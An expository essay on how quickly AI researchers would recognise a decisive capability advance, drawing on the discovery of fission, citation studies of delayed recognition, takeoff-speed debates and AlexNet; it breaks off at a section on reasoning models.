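# How quickly would AI researchers recognise a decisive advance in AI capability?

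## What it means for a field to notice an advance

A field recognises a scientific advance as people come to believe the new result, use it and act on it. This can take days or decades. The speed matters in practice for artificial intelligence (AI) because some safety rules apply only when AI systems reach a stated level of capability, and those rules have no effect until somebody notices that the systems have reached it.

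An AI *model* is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, often many billions, rather than on rules written by a programmer. *Training* sets those numbers. A computer runs the model on examples or tasks, scores the output, adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A *large language model* is a model trained on a huge body of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Such models are neural networks, a method that most AI researchers neglected for long periods. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule that lets developers compare models. A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest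 capability reached by any model at the time.

A *decisive advance* is a technique or system that, once used fully, changes what AI can do by far more than ordinary yearly progress. Ordinary progress is already fast, so this is a high bar. A training method that gave developers several years' worth of improvement at once would meet it, but a new model that scores somewhat better than its predecessor on most benchmarks would not. The definition includes "once used fully" because techniques generally start small. Researchers may first try one on a small model, with little computing power, and report a gain similar to many others.

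The history of a technique usually includes at least three events: someone publishes the idea, someone (often a different person) gets a result that convinces competent people it works, and specialists in general start using it. The *demonstration delay* is the time from first publication to the first convincing result, and the *acceptance delay* is the time from that result to general acceptance and use by specialists. The *response delay* is the further time from specialist acceptance to action by companies and governments.

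It also matters who notices. The researchers who produce a result are normally first, provided that they believe it themselves. Specialists in the same area, rival companies, the wider field and governments may each find out at a different time. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book against building smarter-than-human AI, gives a small example. By late 2024, people who followed AI commonly knew that models could often identify irony in text. In May 2025, the *New York Times* still repeated the claim that scientists had no hard evidence that models could do this.

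### Nuclear fission, 1934 to 1941

Nuclear fission, the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus into two lighter ones, is a well-dated example from physics. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome was probably the first to cause it in a laboratory, though they did not realise it. In the spring of 1934 they began to bombard uranium, element 92 and the heaviest then known, with uncharged particles called neutrons, hoping to make element 93. They found a confusing mixture of new radioactive substances, and by June they were confident enough to publish the claim that they had made an element beyond uranium. Segrè, a member of the group, explains in *The Discovery of Nuclear Fission* (1989) that the substance they took for element 93 behaved as expected because it probably contained technetium (element 43), a fragment of split uranium, an explanation nobody had imagined at the time.

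Ida Noddack, a German chemist, objected almost at once. In an article that reached its journal on 10 September 1934, she criticised the Rome group's chemistry and suggested that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces. Segrè writes that the leading groups in Rome, Berlin and Paris all knew the article, and the German Chemical Society's biography, *Ida Noddack*, says it caused "quite a stir", so the common popular claim that physicists ignored her is a little too strong. But they did not follow up her suggestion. By Segrè's account, Noddack did not test it either. He finds that just as astonishing as the physicists' failure to do so, because he thinks anyone who had grasped the point could easily have discovered fission in 1935.

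This is a participant's hindsight after half a century, and Segrè himself gives reasons to doubt it. The Rome group had placed uranium in front of a detector and covered the uranium with thin aluminium foil to stop the particles it gives off naturally. The foil also stopped the fission fragments, which would otherwise have produced huge electrical pulses in the detector. Segrè does not claim that his colleagues would have understood those pulses. He had heard that a group in Zurich did see them and blamed a fault in the detector. In Paris in 1938, Irène Curie and Pavel Savitch came close to the answer when they found a product that behaved almost exactly like lanthanum, element 57, but they did not say that it was lanthanum.

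The common obstacle was the assumption that the products of uranium would be close to it in the periodic table, because physicists had only ever seen nuclei emit particles carrying one or two units of charge. Meitner and Frisch (1939) acknowledged in *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons* that people had considered much lighter products before, but "always rejected" them "for physical reasons" while the chemistry remained unclear.

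Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann cleared up the chemistry in Berlin in December 1938. They believed that their irradiated uranium contained radium (element 88), which they were extracting together with ordinary barium, a chemically similar element, and they wanted to be certain. When barium bromide crystallises slowly, radium concentrates in the crystals. Known radium did so in their test, but the supposed radium from the uranium, in the same solution, stayed evenly spread through the barium. The only explanation left was that it was barium (element 56). *Concerning the Existence of Alkaline Earth Metals Resulting from Neutron Irradiation* (Hahn and Strassmann, 1939), which the journal received on 22 December, reported this result. They wrote that as chemists they ought to rename the products, but that as nuclear chemists they could not yet bring themselves to take "such a drastic step".

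Hahn had written to his longtime colleague Lise Meitner, by then a refugee in Sweden, and over Christmas she and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. A heavy nucleus behaves somewhat like a drop of liquid held together by surface tension. In uranium, the electric charge of the nucleus nearly cancels that tension, so a single neutron can be enough to make it divide. The two halves then repel each other with an energy of about 200 million electronvolts, compared with a few million from ordinary radioactive decay. Frisch looked for the resulting pulses in Copenhagen and saw them on 13 January 1939.

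The news then spread very fast, and *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) traces it almost day by day. Frisch told Niels Bohr, a leading theorist of the nucleus, on 3 January. Bohr struck his forehead and exclaimed that they had all been fools. He then sailed for New York, and the news reached a physics club at Princeton on 16 January. A team at Columbia University saw the pulses on 25 January, unaware that Frisch had seen them twelve days earlier. Bohr and Fermi told a conference in Washington the next day. Two physicists from the Carnegie Institution left for their laboratory as soon as Fermi finished speaking and, despite leaks in their accelerator, the laboratory confirmed the result on 28 January.

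Sources disagree on some of the dates. Badash and colleagues put the confirmation at Johns Hopkins University on 28 January, while a Carnegie physicist's recollection in the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993) puts it on the Thursday, the 26th. Atomic Archive's *Bohr's Trip to America* has Berkeley confirming fission before the Washington meeting ended. This is hard to reconcile with Badash and colleagues' account that Luis Alvarez of Berkeley learned of fission from a newspaper. The discrepancies are only a matter of days, so they do not affect the comparison with the four years before.

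At Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer first "proved" that fission was impossible. A few hours later he saw the pulses from fission on a screen, and within minutes he suggested that the process should release neutrons. *Nuclear Fission*, a review of the physics written at the end of 1939, dates the first publication to 6 January and describes a "deluge" of others before the end of February.

This speed was possible because several laboratories already had uranium, a neutron source and a suitable detector, the test took only hours, and the signal was too large to dispute. It also depended on interest. Physicists at the California Institute of Technology heard the news from Oppenheimer but did not pursue it because they were busy with light elements. Outsiders would find it much harder to confirm a claim about AI that could be checked only with a very large training run.

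Governments took longer, and how much longer depends on what counts as a response. On 22 April 1939 a Paris group reported that each fission released several neutrons, enough in principle to keep a chain reaction going. Four days later a British minister asked for all the Belgian uranium that the government could obtain, and on 29 April a conference called by the German education ministry decided to secure the uranium stocks in Germany. The British and German governments therefore reacted within about a week of the evidence for a chain reaction, though three months after the evidence for fission. The American effort was slower. The US Navy offered $1,500 for research in the spring of 1939, and a letter from Albert Einstein reached President Roosevelt on 11 October, according to the American Institute of Physics timeline *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942*. A committee then agreed to provide $6,000,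 though Leo Szilard, the physicist who had drafted the letter, estimated that the graphite alone would cost $33,000. Roosevelt authorised preliminary planning for a full-scale bomb programme two years later, on 9 October 1941.

| Delay | Counted from | Counted to | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 10 September 1934: journal receives Noddack's article | 22 December 1938: journal receives Hahn and Strassmann's paper | 4 years 3 months |
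| Acceptance | 22 December 1938 | 28 January 1939: Copenhagen, Columbia and Carnegie have all seen the pulses | 37 days |
| Response, Britain | 28 January 1939 | 26 April 1939: minister seeks Belgian uranium | 3 months |
| Response, United States | 28 January 1939 | 9 October 1941: Roosevelt authorises planning for a bomb programme | 2 years 8 months |

Physicists therefore took either over four years or a few weeks to recognise fission, depending on whether we count from Noddack's suggestion or from the barium result. Some of the end points are also a matter of judgement. If general acceptance requires the flood of papers, it came at the end of February, almost ten weeks after the barium result.

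The table also leaves out how long a field takes to agree on what an advance will lead to. Physicists accepted within weeks that uranium splits, but they disagreed for more than a year about whether this would lead to a weapon. When Szilard proposed around 1 February 1939 that they keep their results secret, Fermi replied "Nuts!", because a chain reaction seemed so remote to him. Bohr argued in April that a bomb would take the entire efforts of a country. British work had almost ended when Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated, early in 1940, that a few kilograms of the rare isotope uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. AI specialists could likewise agree quickly that a technique works but take longer to agree that it is decisive.

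### Four views of a decisive advance in AI

There are four main views of how AI researchers would come to recognise a decisive advance. The first is that it would take years, because important methods have often taken that long to go from publication to general use. The second is that it would take months at most, because rival developers have a strong incentive to copy a technique once it visibly works. The third is that people would not agree at the time on when the advance happened, because capability rises in many overlapping steps and the significance of each is disputed. The fourth is that a few people would know long before everyone else, because the company that makes the advance can use it internally before publishing or releasing anything.

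Someone who says recognition takes years, counting from the first paper, can agree on every fact with someone who says it takes months, counting from the first convincing result.

Past AI methods may have gone unrecognised for a different reason than fission did. If Segrè is right, physicists overlooked fission, even though the equipment of 1935 was enough to find it. An AI method may instead have been unusable when it was published, because computers were too slow or there was too little training data. Such delays are weak evidence of how attentive researchers are, and they would not recur for a technique that worked on the computers already available.

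People also disagree about whether a jump in capability would show up in measurements. AI researchers rely on benchmarks, and on indices that combine them, as physicists relied on detectors in the 1930s. The foil in Rome and the discounted pulses in Zurich show that a large effect can be missing from the readings because of how the experimenters set up the instrument, or can appear in them and be explained away.

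Finally, people differ over how much time would remain after recognition. If Anyone Builds It says there is "a strong chance" that nobody will know that smarter-than-human AI is imminent until it is too late for an international response. Much of its evidence concerns forecasting, which is a separate problem from recognising something that already exists. For instance, the community estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first "truly general AI" moved from 2049 to 2037 to 2033 between 2021 and 2023. But its example of Szilard involves both problems. In 1939 he understood well what fission might lead to, but he still could not have told Roosevelt that the first test was six years away.

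## The view that recognition takes years

The argument for a long delay starts from the history of science as a whole. Gregor Mendel reported in 1865 that pea plants inherit their traits in discrete units, but biologists did not recognise the importance of his finding until about 1900. Most scientists can name a similar case. If such delays are a normal part of research, AI researchers would need some special advantage to avoid them.

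### Known but not used

In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), the molecular biologist Gunther Stent argued that recognition can be slow because some discoveries are "premature", meaning that no series of simple logical steps connects their implications to what the field already accepts. Other scientists may read about such a discovery and even think it important, but they cannot do much with it.

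Stent's main example is the discovery that DNA is the genetic material. Oswald Avery and two colleagues worked with a mutant strain of pneumonia bacteria that could no longer grow a protective capsule. When they added an extract from normal bacteria, some of the mutants grew capsules again. Avery purified the active substance and showed in 1944 that it was DNA. Geneticists discussed the result widely, but when eminent geneticists surveyed the first fifty years of their subject in 1950, only one gave Avery more than a passing mention. That geneticist was a colleague from Avery's institute and had some doubt that the substance was pure DNA.

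The obstacle was chemists' belief that DNA repeated the same four units in the same order along its whole length, which would have left it unable to carry information. By 1950 Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of the four units vary with the source of the DNA. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that when a virus infects a bacterium, most of its DNA goes in and most of its protein stays outside. Geneticists switched to DNA almost at once, and within a few months they were speculating about a genetic code.

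Acceptance of fission took about five weeks after the convincing experiment, and the long wait came before that experiment. If Avery's 1944 experiment on DNA was convincing, acceptance took eight years, which nobody could have predicted from the fission case. But if many geneticists doubted that Avery's DNA was pure, the first convincing result was Hershey and Chase's, and acceptance took months. Stent rejects this second reading, saying that geneticists neither overlooked Avery's work nor mistrusted it.

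Stent did not think the geneticists had been foolish. He cited the experience of Michael Polanyi, who between 1914 and 1916 published a theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces. Polanyi had strong experimental evidence, but leading authorities thought the theory ridiculous because it conflicted with new ideas about electrical forces. Half a century later, Polanyi still held that a scientific community has to presume that evidence against its accepted picture is wrong. Stent added an example from his own time, reports that memories could pass from a trained animal to an untrained one through an injection of tissue extract. Few neurophysiologists bothered to check them, and the experiments proved hard to repeat. If Polanyi is right, ignoring strange results usually saves researchers time, but even able, open-minded researchers will sometimes ignore a correct result.

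### How common long delays are

Single cases cannot show how often recognition is delayed. In *More Delayed Recognition. Part 2. From Inhibin to Scanning Electron Microscopy* (1990), Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, a database of which papers cite which, searched for papers that had ten or fewer citations a year ten years after publication and at least ten times as many after twenty years. About 20 of the 750 most-cited papers in the index met this test. One was Raymond Ahlquist's 1948 paper on the receptors through which adrenaline acts, which averaged eight citations a year until 1958 and reached 134 in 1967. Ahlquist recalled that one journal had rejected the paper and that its idea did not fit what pharmacologists had believed since 1890.

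Anthony van Raan, who studies citation data at Leiden University, gave these papers their usual name, *sleeping beauties*, because other researchers hardly cite them for years and then suddenly cite them heavily. In *Sleeping Beauties in science* (2004), he measured how long the quiet period lasted, how many citations a year each paper received during it, and how many it received in the four years afterwards. Of about a million papers published in 1988, 48 had at most ten citations in their first ten years and more than twenty in the next four. Another 311 had between eleven and twenty in the first ten years and then the same kind of revival. With milder criteria, van Raan estimated that there were between 100 and 1,000 such papers a year, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the total, though people usually quote the lower figure.

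Van Raan found that the number of sleeping beauties falls roughly with the 6.6th power of the citation rate after the revival, so a revival twice as strong is about a hundred times as rare. The most extreme case was Larry Romans's 1986 paper on a theory of gravity in ten dimensions, which nobody else cited for ten years. Joseph Polchinski came across the same phenomenon independently in 1995, and a colleague remembered Romans's paper, probably because Romans had worked at the same institute.

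All these counts depend on where the researcher sets the thresholds. *Forsaking your own* (Mir and Ausloos, 2025) gives the example of Garfield's 1980 essay on delayed recognition. The essay had ten citations from other people by 2004 and gained twenty more between 2007 and 2010, so it counts as a sleeping beauty by van Raan's criteria. It fails Garfield's, partly because his test counts self-citations and 16 of the essay's first 21 citations came from Garfield.

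### The beauty coefficient

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, did away with thresholds. They gave every paper a *beauty coefficient*, B, which combines how long the paper went uncited with how sharply its citations then rose. To calculate it, plot the paper's citations year by year and draw a straight line from the publication year to the peak year. For each year up to the peak, subtract the actual citations from the height of the line, and divide the gap by that year's citations, or by 1 if there were none. B is the sum of the results:

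B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), for every year t from publication to the peak

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t and ℓₜ is the height of the line in that year. The division makes a gap count for less in a year when the paper received several citations. The calculation for a paper with 0, 0, 1, 0, 2 and 20 citations in its first six years is as follows.

| Years after publication | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
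|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Height of the line | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Gap | 0 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 14 | 0 |
| Divide by | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| Contribution to B | 0 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 7 | 0 |

The contributions add up to B = 30. A paper whose citations rose steadily through 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 would follow the line exactly and have B = 0, and one whose citations rose quickly and then levelled off would have a negative B. Ke and colleagues also define an awakening year, the year in which citations lie furthest below the line. In the example it is year 4, just before the jump.

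They calculated B for 22,379,244 papers with at least one citation, from journals covering most research fields between 1900 and 2011. Most values were low, but there was no gap between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties. The top 1% began at a B of about 33, so the paper in the table would just miss it, and the top thousand began at about 318. Some papers with the highest values had a surge in citations after most of a century. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to data had a B of 3,978 and an awakening year of 2002. The 1935 paper in which Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen questioned whether quantum mechanics is complete had a B of 2,258 and an awakening year of 1994.

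*Are "Sleeping Beauties" to be expected?*, published in 2005, pointed out that if citation is a random process, some neglected papers will take off by chance, whatever their worth. Ke and colleagues tested a version of this idea on physics papers. They shuffled the citations at random, keeping each paper's total and never letting a paper cite a later one. The highest B in the shuffled data was 30, while some real papers had values above 1,000. A second model, in which papers with many citations attract more, also fell far short of the highest real values, so these simple kinds of chance do not explain the extreme cases.

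Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* (2023) takes the study to mean that sleeping beauties are at least a hundred times as common as van Raan thought, which would be about 1% of papers. But the 1% includes every paper with a B above 33, and the table shows that a paper can come close to this after a slow start of only four years.

A high B does not necessarily mean a long delay either. If the paper in the table had peaked at 200 citations instead of 20, and everything else were the same, its B would be 318. That would place it in the top thousand of 22 million papers, even though it peaked five years after publication. In a field where successful papers collect hundreds of citations a year, a fairly short delay can therefore produce a very high score. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that comparing B between disciplines or periods may be problematic. Working out how long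 recognition took requires looking at the dates and at what happened between them.

### What the citations record

Pearson's paper describes an early form of principal component analysis, which reduces a large set of measurements to a smaller number of variables. Scientists began citing the paper more often in 2002, but they had not rediscovered the method. As Works in Progress points out, basic statistics courses already taught it, and researchers in fields from psychology to palaeontology used it. Ronald Fisher's exact test, a standard statistical test from 1922 with an apparent awakening in 2006, has the same history. Einstein's paper was famous from the start. Niels Bohr disputed it for the rest of Einstein's life, and the citations came after experimenters had learned to test the question. Physics Today's *Kissed by a prince* (2015) describes several other physics papers that also had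 to wait for experiments to catch up.

Citation records can also make it look as if researchers overlooked a discovery when they had no use for it yet. Osamu Shimomura's group first reported green fluorescent protein, which makes a jellyfish glow, in 1962. Shimomura later said that at the time he "didn't know any use of" it. In 1994 Martin Chalfie and colleagues showed that it could mark cells in living organisms, and biologists took it up quickly. The 32 years between the two papers were therefore all demonstration delay, whereas Avery's eight years, on Stent's reading, were all acceptance delay. A citation curve starts at publication, so it doesn't separate the two, and disagreements about AI are mostly about acceptance delay.

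The researchers who were slow to recognise a paper were not always specialists in its field. About 80% of the top thousand sleeping beauties received at least three quarters of their citations from outside their own discipline. Ke and colleagues suggest that a community in another field often discovers that an old paper is relevant to its work. This pattern is relevant if a decisive advance in AI depends on an idea that already exists in, say, statistics or physics, but it is much weaker evidence of how quickly AI researchers would notice something a colleague had published.

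Citation counts also lag behind recognition. A researcher has to read a paper, build on it and publish the result before a citation appears, and most studies count citations by calendar year. The 37 days in which physicists accepted fission would hardly show up in such data. Citation counts are good for finding delays of decades but poor for distinguishing a delay of two months from one of a year.

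### Why specialists miss new work

Another line of research identifies unusual papers and follows what happens to them. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) examined the journals cited in 661,643 research articles published in 2001. If a paper cited two journals that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together, they counted the pair as a new combination of knowledge. Each new pair scored 1 minus the similarity between its two journals. Journals were more similar the more often other papers cited each of them alongside the same third journals. A paper's novelty was the sum of its new pairs' scores. About 89% of papers had no new pairs, and the top 1% in each subject were classed as "highly novel".

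Over fifteen years, a highly novel paper had 57% higher odds of being among the 1% most cited in its subject and year than a comparable paper with no new combinations. Its odds of ending up among the least-cited tenth were also 15% higher. Judged on less than three years of citations, however, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be in the top 1%, and they moved ahead only from the fourth year. Moderately novel papers, which had at least one new combination but a lower novelty score, took at least nine years to gain a clear advantage.

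Highly novel papers gained recognition most slowly in their home fields. For the first seven years, they were less likely than other papers to be among the most cited there, and even after fifteen years they had no advantage. In other fields, their odds of being among the most cited were 95% higher. They also tended to appear in less prominent journals than comparable papers, but this did not fully explain the delay, because highly novel papers in leading journals were also slow to gain citations.

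Wang and colleagues illustrate their measure with a 2004 paper by Winfried Denk and Heinz Horstmann. Denk and Horstmann put a cutting machine inside an electron microscope, which let them photograph the surface of a piece of tissue, shave off a thin slice and photograph the next layer. This automated the collection of images detailed enough to trace the thinnest nerve fibres and identify connections between individual nerve cells. The paper cited 19 journals, which make 171 possible pairs, and nine of these were new. It appeared in a prominent biology journal, and the method worked as described and became important for mapping the brain, but the paper did not reach the top 1% in biology until 2012.

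This is better evidence for the view than the sleeping beauties are, because it covers all the papers of one year, not only the ones that eventually became famous. It also suggests much shorter delays, since the penalty for highly novel work typically lasted about three years, and some of this was the time other researchers needed to write and publish their own papers. A new AI method that combined two well-known techniques from the same few conferences might not count as novel by this measure, because its reference list would look ordinary.

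Recognition may take longer in larger fields. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They argue that when papers arrive too fast, readers stop judging each one on its merits and instead relate it to work they already know. New ideas also compete with one another for attention, so none gradually builds a following.

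Chu and Evans's data fit this account. In a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year, the list of the fifty most-cited papers changes a great deal from one year to the next, with a rank correlation of 0.25 (1 would mean an identical order). At 100,000 papers a year, the correlation is 0.74. They also measured disruption, counting a paper as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without also citing the older work it drew on. About 49% of papers were disruptive in fields with 1,000 papers a year, compared with 13% in fields with 100,000. Artificial intelligence was one of the ten largest subjects in the data, even though the data predate the recent boom.

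Large fields tend to be old, and old fields may settle on a set of standard papers for reasons unrelated to crowding. Chu and Evans tried to separate the effects of size and age in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*. With the year held constant, ten times as many papers raised the rank correlation by 0.09, about as much as fifteen years of ageing. They do not claim this proves that size is the cause. Citing the standard papers may also be partly habit. A researcher can cite the same famous paper as everybody else in the introduction and still use a method published last month.

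One of Chu and Evans's results counts against a slow rise to recognition in AI. They estimated how long successful papers took to enter the 0.1% most cited in their field. For papers from 1980, the median was nine years in a field with 1,000 papers a year and less than one year in a field with 100,000. So in a crowded field, fewer papers become famous, and those that do tend to become famous almost immediately. Whether a decisive advance would be recognised quickly or overlooked probably depends on how impressive its first published result is. If the result is obviously large, crowding may hardly matter. But a technique whose first paper reports a small improvement on a small model would be one of a great many, and researchers might not return to it for years.

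### How much of this applies to AI

Garfield changed his view in the same year that van Raan named the sleeping beauties. In *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, Glänzel and Garfield (2004) followed 450,000 articles from 1980 and found only 60 that had few citations for five years and many in the next fifteen. They concluded that scientists cite nearly all significant research well within three to five years.

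The 60 papers are only about 1.3 in 10,000 of all papers, but most papers never become important, so it is more useful to know what share of the important ones had to wait. Garfield's earlier count gives a rough estimate of 2.7%, or 20 of the 750 most-cited papers. That is some two hundred times the share that Glänzel and Garfield found, though the ratio is only approximate because the two tests differ. Both counts still suggest that waiting a decade or more is unusual even for work of great importance. A delay of three to five years is "soon" by the standards of citation research, but in AI it would span several generations of models.

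None of these studies can count good ideas that nobody ever returned to. In 2000, Pearson's paper would have looked like any other old paper with few citations, and some good papers must look the same now. The real number of missed discoveries is therefore higher than the measured number, but nobody knows by how much. Van Raan told Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, that most unnoticed papers will stay unnoticed "simply because they are not interesting". That is surely right, but a handful of exceptions would be enough to matter.

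A method can come into wide use even when an early paper describing it is rarely cited. In 1946 Otto Bessey, Oliver Lowry and M. J. Brock published a way of measuring an enzyme in blood. Before publishing, they learned that two Japanese chemists had already used the same compound for the same purpose. By 1988 their paper had over 2,200 citations, while the Japanese papers, written in German, had fewer than 50 and 66. A researcher who looked only at the Japanese papers would wrongly conclude that scientists had overlooked a method that biochemists were using widely. AI researchers could likewise adopt a neglected technique by reinventing it.

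There is some direct evidence on computing, though it is old. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, van Raan (2015) searched engineering and computer science for "sleeping beauties", which he defined as papers from 1980 to 1994 that averaged at most one citation a year for ten years and at least five a year for the next ten. He found 367 among the 1,155,532 papers that had started equally slowly. Physics had 389 among a slightly smaller number, so computing and engineering do not stand out. Across the fields he studied, more than half of the sleeping beauties were about applications, which is evidence against the idea that only abstract theory is recognised late.

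Only about one in 3,100 of the slow starters in engineering and computer science later became even moderately well cited, so anyone searching old papers for neglected ideas would have to reject thousands for each one worth having. Few academics would have the time. An AI company has far more reason to try, because a method that makes training cheaper is worth a great deal to it, and its staff can often test an idea by running some code. They can also use AI models to read the papers. In 2023, Works in Progress reported that AI systems for finding hypotheses in the literature still produced many useless ones. Models have become far more capable since then, and past rates of neglect may already overstate how often good ideas in AI research are overlooked.

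The overlooked papers in van Raan's two studies all came out after the Science Citation Index existed, although Garfield had hoped the index would prevent scientists from overlooking useful work. Better searching helps when the right people have not read a paper, but it would have done little for Avery, whose result geneticists knew well. An AI researcher might similarly read about a new technique, understand it, and set it aside because there seemed to be good reasons why it could not lead to progress.

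## The view that a working advance is noticed within months

People who expect a decisive advance to be recognised quickly mostly argue that a working system is much harder to ignore than a promising idea. A researcher can read about an idea and set it aside without losing anything, but if a rival's system is already beating the researcher's own, customers, investors and reviewers will compare the two. This claim concerns only the acceptance delay, so it is compatible with everything citation studies show about neglected papers.

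### The argument from competition

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the method of training models from human feedback, gave the best-known version of the argument in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano revisited older arguments by the economist Robin Hanson and added new ones. His essay is about how abruptly AI will change the world, but its reasoning also bears on how long a large improvement could go unused.

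If a technology is obviously valuable, many people will work on it, try many approaches, and take the large, easy gains first. Most of the remaining gains are small, so progress in fields with a lot of money tends to be gradual. Christiano expects the same in the run-up to the most powerful AI systems. If somebody can raise a sum of money to train a system that could take over the world, somebody else could probably have raised half as much six months earlier to train a less powerful one that would still transform the world. The earlier project would have made enormous profits in the meantime.

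In online discussions in 2021, Christiano said that a new approach usually starts out worse than the existing one and takes work to catch up. In a small field, nobody may pay attention until it has overtaken the old method, but in a large field people usually start investing well before then, as he thinks they did with solar power, digital computers and early cars. This could be true even though Chu and Evans found that new papers struggle to become prominent in large fields. They counted citations, which a paper gains only if people read it, whereas Christiano is talking about investors funding approaches whose performance they can already see.

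The board game Go is an awkward case for this view. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to advance much more abruptly, pointed to DeepMind's Go programs, which overtook the best human players from 2016 onwards. Christiano first estimated that the strongest of them was five or six years ahead of the earlier trend, then redid the calculation and settled on about ten. He thinks this happened because hardly anyone had spent money on Go before DeepMind put a large team on it. That is plausible, but it makes the argument harder to apply, because a neglected technique might have as few people working on it as Go once did, even though AI as a whole is now a very crowded field.

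Yudkowsky also argues that some technologies barely work until they cross a threshold. A nuclear reactor just short of a self-sustaining chain reaction produces very little power, even though its design is almost identical to a working reactor's. Similarly, nobody built a currency with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and got a tenth of its transactions. If AI has a threshold like this, there might be little to notice beforehand. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, thinks a small group could cross it before rivals had reason to pay attention. Neither objection implies that rivals would be slow to react once they saw the result.

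### Sudden jumps in older technologies

AI Impacts, a project founded by researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, tried to find out how often technologies improve suddenly. It asked the public for historical examples, and Discover magazine reported that a strong one could earn the sender between $50 and $500.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 37 trends, such as the height of the tallest building, the price of books and the strength of chess programs. For each new record, the researchers extended the earlier trend and counted how many years of progress at the old rate it represented. Grace calls a jump large if it represented more than a century of progress at the old rate, and robust if it was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

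Ten events met both conditions. The clearest case is the first nuclear weapons, which in 1945 were about 4,500 times as effective as TNT. Over about a thousand years before that, the best explosive had gone from half as effective as TNT to twice as effective. The other nine were the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the intercontinental ballistic missile and a ceramic that superconducts at unusually high temperatures.

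Thirty-two percent of the trends contained at least one large, robust jump. Grace treats this share as an upper limit for technology in general, because the project chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. These jumps made up about 14% of all progress in the trends, and an average trend had one roughly every thousand years.

The results give Christiano moderate support. Trends in the features of individual products, such as the size of ships, averaged two large jumps each, compared with 0.3 for other trends. The *Great Eastern*, for instance, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and lost money on it for years. Jumps seem to be rarer in what buyers mainly care about, although Grace warns that much of the data is unreliable and that the method involved many judgement calls.

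A careful observer could have predicted some of the jumps. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the fastest ocean liners of that decade. Aeroplanes then gained speed and range, but none could cross the Atlantic until 1919, so ships kept the record for crossing it. By then, the aeroplane that could make the crossing was about four times as fast as the best liner. People who followed aviation could have seen this coming, even though it looked like more than a century's worth of progress at once to anyone who followed only Atlantic crossings.

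The study measured how suddenly technologies improved, not how soon people noticed or acted. When the first transatlantic cable carried messages in 1858, the public noticed almost immediately, and there was a parade on Broadway to celebrate. But the cable failed after about a month, and engineers took another eight years to get a second one working. Grace attributes this slow response mostly to a lack of support.

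Only two of the trends, computer chess and image recognition, concerned AI. Chess programs improved so smoothly that one four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. In image recognition, Grace found that the neural network AlexNet was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. But AlexNet changed how almost everyone in computer vision worked, so specialists may react strongly to an advance that looks modest by historical standards.

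### AlexNet and image recognition

In the ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Each program made five guesses per photograph and was marked wrong if none was correct. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, which used the training photographs to learn what visual patterns to look for. The runner-up combined several sets of features that researchers had designed by hand.

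The official results, ImageNet (2012), give an error rate of 15.3% for the best version of AlexNet, the Toronto team's system, and 26.2% for the runner-up's best entry. The Toronto entry used extra training data, but a version without it still had an error rate of 16.4%. By comparison, four variants of the runner-up's system were all within one percentage point of each other. The organisers' later analysis, ImageNet (2013), found that AlexNet did better on nearly all categories, so the gap did not come from a few easy ones.

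Other teams could check the result cheaply, because AlexNet had trained in about a week on two graphics cards made for computer games and Krizhevsky released the code. Most teams in the 2013 contest used the same general type of network, known as a convolutional network or ConvNet. In *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (2014), a member of the lab that ran the contest described the methods in that year's entries as "ConvNet ensembles all over the place".

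Specialists in image recognition therefore took between one and two years to accept the method, counting from the announcement of the results in October 2012. This is slower than the "months" that supporters of this view have in mind, though a yearly contest cannot show exactly when people switched. The starting point is also debatable, because convolutional networks had won smaller image-recognition contests in 2011, after decades in which few computer vision researchers used them. If one of those wins should already have convinced people, acceptance took about a year longer.

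### Reasoning models

A *reasoning model* works through a problem at length in writing before it answers. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. It trained them by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI published graphs showing that results improved with more of this training and with more working per answer, but it did not publish the method's details.

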